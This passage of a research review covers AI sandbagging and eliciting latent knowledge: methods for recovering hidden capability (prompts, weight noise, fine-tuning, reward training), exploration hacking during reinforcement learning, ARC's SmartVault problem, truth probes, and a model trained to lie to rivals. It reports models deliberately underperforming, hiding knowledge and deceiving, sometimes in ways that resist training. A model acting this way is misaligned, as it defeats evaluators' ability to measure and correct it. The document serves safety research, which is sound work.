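The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. "Base" and "chat" are two versions of Mistral, and the chat version was given extra training to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared opening for the reply | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
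| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training at selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Simple prompts worked as well as any other method on the password-locked models, but nobody had trained those models to resist prompting, which makes the result less reassuring. Prompts also had unpredictable effects on models instructed to sandbag. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a test of academic knowledge from 27% to 73%, but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 24% to 16%.

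*Noise injection*, which Le and colleagues attribute to Tice and colleagues, adds small random numbers to a model's weights. If sandbagging is more fragile than the capability it hides, a little noise should disrupt the sandbagging first. This often helped with models instructed to sandbag. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 27% to 56% on average, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 17% to 41%, although Llama's result varied widely between runs. GPT-OSS-20B did not improve.

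Noise helped much less with models that had been trained to sandbag. It recovered at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' 11 kinds of password-locked model. In a separate test on programming tasks, described further in the next sections, moderate noise temporarily improved a sandbagging model's code, and more noise ruined it. When the model was not sandbagging, the same noise only made it worse. Improvement after adding noise is therefore a useful warning sign of sandbagging, but noise is a poor way to get good work out of a model.

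### Training on demonstrations

Fine-tuning has been tested longest on tasks that require more than a one-letter answer. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on password-locked models that wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and explained errors in code. Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. This is consistent with the later auditing game, in which training on one demonstration raised a sandbagging model's accuracy above its level with the password.

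Multiple-choice questions needed several hundred demonstrations. A worked solution shows the model how to make a serious attempt, whereas a single-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. This may partly explain why fine-tuning did so poorly on the password-locked Mistral models in the table.

Demonstrations on one kind of problem also helped with others. In a model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one improved performance on the other. Training sometimes restored performance even on subjects they had locked with a different password. This is encouraging for a tester who can demonstrate solutions to easy problems but not hard ones.

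However, all these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. The models did unlock eventually, but those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked later. A leading model that learned to sandbag during its main training might likewise be harder to unlock.

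The quality of the demonstrations matters too. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not fix this. If a model is better at a task than any person or trusted model, no one can provide demonstrations that match its ability.

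### Training on rewards

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a tester without good demonstrations can reward good answers instead. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple form of reinforcement learning called *expert iteration*. In each round, a locked model wrote 640 solutions, and the researchers kept the 64 best and fine-tuned the model on them. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the model's hidden ability to write programs.

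It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems, so there were hardly any good solutions to keep. Training first on demonstrations of middling quality and then on rewards often led to high accuracy in fewer steps. The demonstrations get the model to make some reasonable attempts, and training on rewards then reinforces the best of them. According to Tan and colleagues, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) also followed weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

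### When a model avoids what training would reward

The failure on mathematics was an accidental result of how the researchers had built the model, but a model could also cause such a failure deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title to mean a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If attempt $i$ gets reward $r_i$ and the average is $\bar r$, the size and direction of the change depend on

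$$r_i - \bar r$$

When every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. Suppose a model writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts, and training uses eight attempts per problem. Fewer than 1% of these groups of eight will contain a working program, so training will have almost nothing to reinforce. The tester will see a flat learning curve, as they would if the model had reached its real limit.

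Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to underperform in particular contexts. One version passed about 65% of the tests on programming tasks, but only about 20% when the code contained a sign that it came from a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower figure in versions strongly trained to underperform, although it doubled or tripled performance in weakly trained ones. Another version answered biology questions using a search tool. Reinforcement learning rewarded accuracy, but this model's accuracy fell on prompts marked as evaluations while improving on unmarked ones.

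Models that were only instructed to underperform stopped doing so during training. On one programming test, such a model returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a model that had been trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500.

Demonstrations avoid the problem because the model does not generate its own training examples. About 100 steps of fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fully restored the strongly trained programming model. The researchers kept only the good solutions, so a weaker model may be able to supply the demonstrations when the tester can check them.

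Exploration hacking is therefore most worrying on tasks with few good demonstrations, such as problems too hard for people or trusted models to solve. Those may also be the problems where developers most want to know what a model can do.

Detailed scoring makes exploration hacking harder. If a program has to pass ten tests, one failed attempt may pass three and another five, and training can favour the second. Jang and colleagues found their programming tasks harder for a model to resist than multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong.

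The researchers also looked for this behaviour in leading models that nobody had trained to show it. They told each model that it was in reinforcement learning, and in some versions also gave it a motive and a strategy for underperforming. When given little information, the models mostly answered honestly or held back for safety reasons. When given all of it, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 points.

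When 12 models had to find the information in files instead, a judge model classified 18% of runs as exploration hacking when the files held the least information and 23% when they held the most. No real training took place in these tests, so they show that some models would attempt exploration hacking but don't show that they would succeed. The models are also older than the current leading ones.

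### Could a probe supply the missing signal?

A probe might help when every attempt fails and earns the same reward. Suppose a model writes eight programs that pass no tests. If a probe detects less sandbagging in one of them, a tester could reward that one, and the model could learn from the difference in reward.

But this would reward the model for appearing to try, and would carry the usual risks of training on a probe's score. If none of the eight programs is a real attempt, the differences between their scores may be meaningless.

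A tester could use a probe that picks right answers to label several hundred multiple-choice questions, then fine-tune the model on those labels. Some labels would be wrong, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that imperfect demonstrations can still recover part of a hidden capability. Training on one kind of task sometimes restores performance on another, so the tester could then check whether the model had also begun to write better programs. This would fail on a model that sandbags only on programming, because its multiple-choice answers would already be honest.

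Editing the activations may restart learning better than training on a probe's labels, because the edit can make the model produce good attempts instead of only ranking bad ones. The tester could apply the edit while the model writes programs, keep the programs that pass the tests, and train the unedited model on them. Neither method was part of the experiments above. The edit would still need a few honest examples, but they could come from easy questions on another subject, which are much easier to get than demonstrations of the task itself.

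## Does reading internal states solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Reading internal states solves only part of the problem. It can recover an answer without the model's cooperation, but if nobody can check that answer, it may be what a person would believe rather than what the model knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this difficulty using the example of a diamond in a vault.

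### An accurate forecast that leaves out the theft

An AI runs the vault, called the SmartVault. The vault has many moving parts that can work together to stop a thief, often in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

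Some plans produce a video that looks fine even though the outcome is bad. For example, a thief might put up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond, then take the real one. The predictor has to take the screen into account to get the video right, so in some sense it knows about the theft, but it outputs only the video.

Unlike a password-locked model, the predictor may have no prompt that makes it reveal what it knows. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but in their clearest cases, a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event because something in its computation tracks that event.

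To get at this knowledge, they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They deliberately ask about the world, not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The predictor in this example isn't lying, since the camera will show a diamond, so a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong.

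### Two reporters that pass the same training

The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations that people understand. A weak AI could run the vault for a while, so that people could easily spot any tampering and label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer correctly about plans that people can't follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

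| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

The two reporters answer differently only in the last case, which people cannot label correctly. More examples of the other cases don't help, because both reporters already get them right. If an example of the last case got into the training data, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

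To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues considered having the person who plans the tampering also label the result, since that person knows about tricks that other viewers would miss. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

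AI assistants could help people understand more, but perhaps not enough, because training a model to predict something may take far less compute than training one to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Training a system that could also explain why they fold that way might take much more compute.

People might also be unable to find the diamond in the predictor's description of the world. People think in terms of objects, while the predictor might use atoms, or something people have no name for. An ontology is the set of things a system uses to describe the world, and Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two ontologies *ontology identification*. They consider it a central part of the problem, but are unsure whether it makes up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

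### A probe is a small reporter

A truth probe trained on people's labels is a very small reporter that answers one kind of question, so the same objection applies to it.

A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person by itself, but it might not need to, because the model it reads may already represent what people believe. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. Contrast-consistent search did something similar when it followed Alice's opinion.

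Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone. The second is 2 if a person would believe it is there and −2 if not. In every training example people are right, so the vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A difference-of-means probe trained on these examples has direction (2, 4) and a threshold of zero. After a theft that nobody can see, the vector is (−1, 2). Its score is 2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 6, which is above the threshold, so the probe wrongly classifies the diamond as present.

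Suppose the second number is 0.5 or −0.5 instead. The direction becomes (2, 1), and the unseen theft scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the same method gives the right answer. The labels are identical in both cases, so the result depends on how strongly the model represents each property, which the people training the probe don't know.

### Does simplicity favour the truth?

Simpler reporters might be more likely to be honest, because a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator needs a model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for each question, which is close to what a probe does. Each honest reporter would then need only one dictionary entry, which should be much shorter than a model of a person.

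Their counterexample is a larger predictor, which may need a longer dictionary while the model of a person stays the same size. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that move around the grid. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If a pattern covers a million cells, this could take a million bits, but a human simulator may need to store only the fact that the object moves diagonally.

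Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it. A direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas a human simulator has to work out from the video what a human would believe. If the training questions are hard enough, honest reporting might therefore be faster. They found no set of questions that guarantees this, but could not rule one out.

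A linear probe is about as simple and fast as a reporter can be. That helps if the model represents the relevant fact in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum. If translating it takes a more complicated calculation, no linear probe can be the direct translator, and the best-scoring probe may track something else that is easier to extract.

How likely this is depends on the model. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well share most human concepts, and evidence from truth probes suggests that they share some. Christiano and colleagues accept this possibility but worry that models could become harder to understand as they surpass people. They reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it would fail, so their counterexamples show only that a probe could fail, not that it does on a particular model. They found it plausible, at least at first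 sight, that training on easy questions would work.

### 197 attempts at a solution

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ways to elicit latent knowledge. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then gave new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, so the prizes did not mean the problem was solved.

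Some of the proposals would be natural ways to improve a probe. Several people suggested penalising a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations, since an honest reporter should only need those that concern the diamond. But a reporter may need even fewer to predict what a person will believe. For example, once a thief controls the camera, it is clear that viewers will see a diamond, even if the thief has not yet decided whether to take it.

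Another suggestion was to train many reporters and keep those that agree. This does not help if the reporters are all human simulators, because those would also agree. A group of probes trained on the same kind of labels has the same weakness.

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly as the situation changes. Suppose a thief puts up the screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The thefts are almost the same, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there". The difficulty is measuring how similar two situations are. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes what they represent.

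Other entrants suggested starting with a predictor simple enough to translate, then updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. Similarly, AI researchers commonly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of making predictions. The reporter then has to learn a new translation from scratch, and it might be easier to simulate a person instead.

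### Unwillingness and unverifiability

A tester may fail to get an answer because the model won't give it, or may get an answer but be unable to check it. These are separate problems, which one might call *unwillingness* and *unverifiability*.

A sandbagging model is often hard to test mainly because it is unwilling to answer. The tester can still check what internal methods recover. If a probe picks 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, the tester can look up the date, and if an edit to the activations gets the model to write a program, the tester can run it. Internal reading is well suited to such cases. Dingeto's recognition probe worked on several models that withheld answers, and researchers could measure how well it worked because they had the answer key.

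The SmartVault has the opposite problem. People can read all of its predictor's activations, and the predictor isn't refusing to do anything, but they can't tell whether the reporter has translated the activations correctly. A highly capable model that hides what it knows could present both problems at once. A probe might then get around the model's refusal to answer but give the tester a reading that nobody can check.

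Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that an unverifiable reading can still be useful if its errors occur in different cases from errors in the tester's other evidence. Suppose thieves fool the people watching the camera in 10 out of 100 thefts, and a probe misses 20. If the errors are independent, both will miss only about 2 thefts. But if the probe's output matches what people would believe, it will miss all 10 thefts that the people miss, so it adds nothing.

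Better access to the model's internal states does not remove the ambiguity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, instead of an external decoder, to reveal what the model knows. This persona can draw on much more of the model's computation than a probe can, but it also has more than enough capacity to simulate a person instead of revealing the model's knowledge. A tester would still need evidence about which it had learned to do.

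### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

Mallen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the problem that ARC posed. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob.

Bob's mistakes are systematic. When adding, he gives the true sum with its first digit raised by one. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the eastern hemisphere. To answer as both characters, a model has to keep track of which one is in the prompt.

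The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, to represent the cases that people can check. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable. A probe that had learned to detect what the model was about to say would match Bob's answers.

They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful readings the probe closed:

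$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, 0.53, came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method, logistic regression on activations from both possible answers to each question, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the test changed the character but not the difficulty, the same method recovered 89%.

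Probes on middle layers usually gave the right answer whichever character was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. A tester could apply this rule without any examples of untruthful answers.

Contrast-consistent search can learn without labels, but this did not help with the hard questions. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions.

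These results are encouraging for probes, but they have limits. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made those answers easier to read. The main alternative to the truth was Bob's answer, which follows a crude rule. In the SmartVault, the alternative is what a careful person would believe, which matches the truth far more often and is much harder to distinguish from it.

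### What later experiments found

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can fail badly when two labels agree throughout its training. In the paper's main experiment, a model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally that number but tell a rival the other one. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time.

A probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the last layer, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. In conversations with allies, the true number is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training labels fit both equally well. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true number was still readable. The probe trained only on conversations with allies also worked at some earlier layers, much as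 Mallen and colleagues had found.

In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes each classified every ally conversation in a test set correctly, but on the same set of rival conversations their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Christiano and colleagues described the same ambiguity theoretically, though their competing label was a person's belief and here it was the prescribed answer.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the prompt stated the secret number, so the successful probe may simply have detected a copy of it. When models had to work out the number by comparing two quantities, probes could still find it in the deeper layers, but those models lied less consistently.

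Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of deception, which a tester who has caught a model lying may have. In the SmartVault, the equivalent examples would be thefts that fool everyone, so nobody could label them.

Evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on easy questions work on harder ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, than probes trained on MMLU questions themselves. This suggests clean, easy examples can sometimes be better training data than examples of the target task. But other researchers found that truth probes transferred poorly to new subjects or to statements that combined several facts.

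Training a model to please people may make a probe that works on plain facts less reliable where the model has learned to tell people what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues found that probes carried over between ordinary truths and sycophantic answers much better in base models than in the chat models made from them. The additional training had apparently moved the two farther apart in the activations.

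### Why known answers cannot settle it

Researchers need correct answers to score a reporter. As Mallen and colleagues note, this makes it impractical to experiment on questions that even experts struggle with. The usual solution is to hide some answers from the people or probes being tested and have experts who know those answers do the scoring. This can show that a probe does better than the people who labelled its training data.

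Testing a probe on questions that experts can score cannot show that it does better than the experts. On all of those questions, the truth matches what a sufficiently well-informed person would believe, so the test cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks that person's beliefs. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar objection to proposals to train a reporter on increasingly careful human judgements. The reporter might learn to imitate a judge more careful than any in its training data, and still fail when something fools that judge.

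Several people entered proposals based on simulated worlds, where the answers are also known. A researcher could record where the diamond really is, even when the simulated camera shows something else, and train the reporter on that. ARC doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations, or that a reporter that was honest in a simulation would stay honest in the real world. Similarly, a method that works on model organisms might not work on other models.

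A stronger test would use questions whose answers emerge later, such as forecasts or mathematical conjectures, and record the probe's readings before anyone knew the answers. If the probe did well where informed people had been wrong, it could not merely be reading what people believed at the time. But it might be reading what people would come to believe once the evidence was in, and a probe that did so would miss a theft that nobody ever discovers.

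Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models were too weak to test some of these problems directly. Stronger models make it easier to find questions on which a model knows more than people do, but they don't provide a trustworthy answer key for those questions.

### What ARC has pursued since

ARC has moved from searching for a better way to train reporters to trying to explain why a network behaves as it does. One resulting idea is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Normally the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. When a thief puts up a screen, it forecasts the same picture for a different reason. A tool that detected this change could raise an alarm without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

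Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their quirky models. They recorded probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of up to 0.95, averaged over the sets of questions. But the detector also scored well above chance on sets where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so it may partly have been responding to the unfamiliar name rather than to a different way of reaching an answer.

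*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* now lists this kind of detection as an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. ARC's main aim is broader. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. Testing on random inputs works poorly for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

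The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the more specific goal the center adopted in 2025, to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. The work is still far from applying to leading AI systems. Hilton's experiments used transformers with one to four layers, and the center has since launched a public contest on networks with random weights.

Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, explains the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Researchers would explain why a model does well in training, then use the explanation to predict when the model would stop doing well. For example, they might find that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. This would directly address the difficulty of distinguishing a direct translator from a human simulator, because the two reporters give the same answers in training for different reasons.

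The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true and the second is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people so broadly that the work of ARC's researchers is obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
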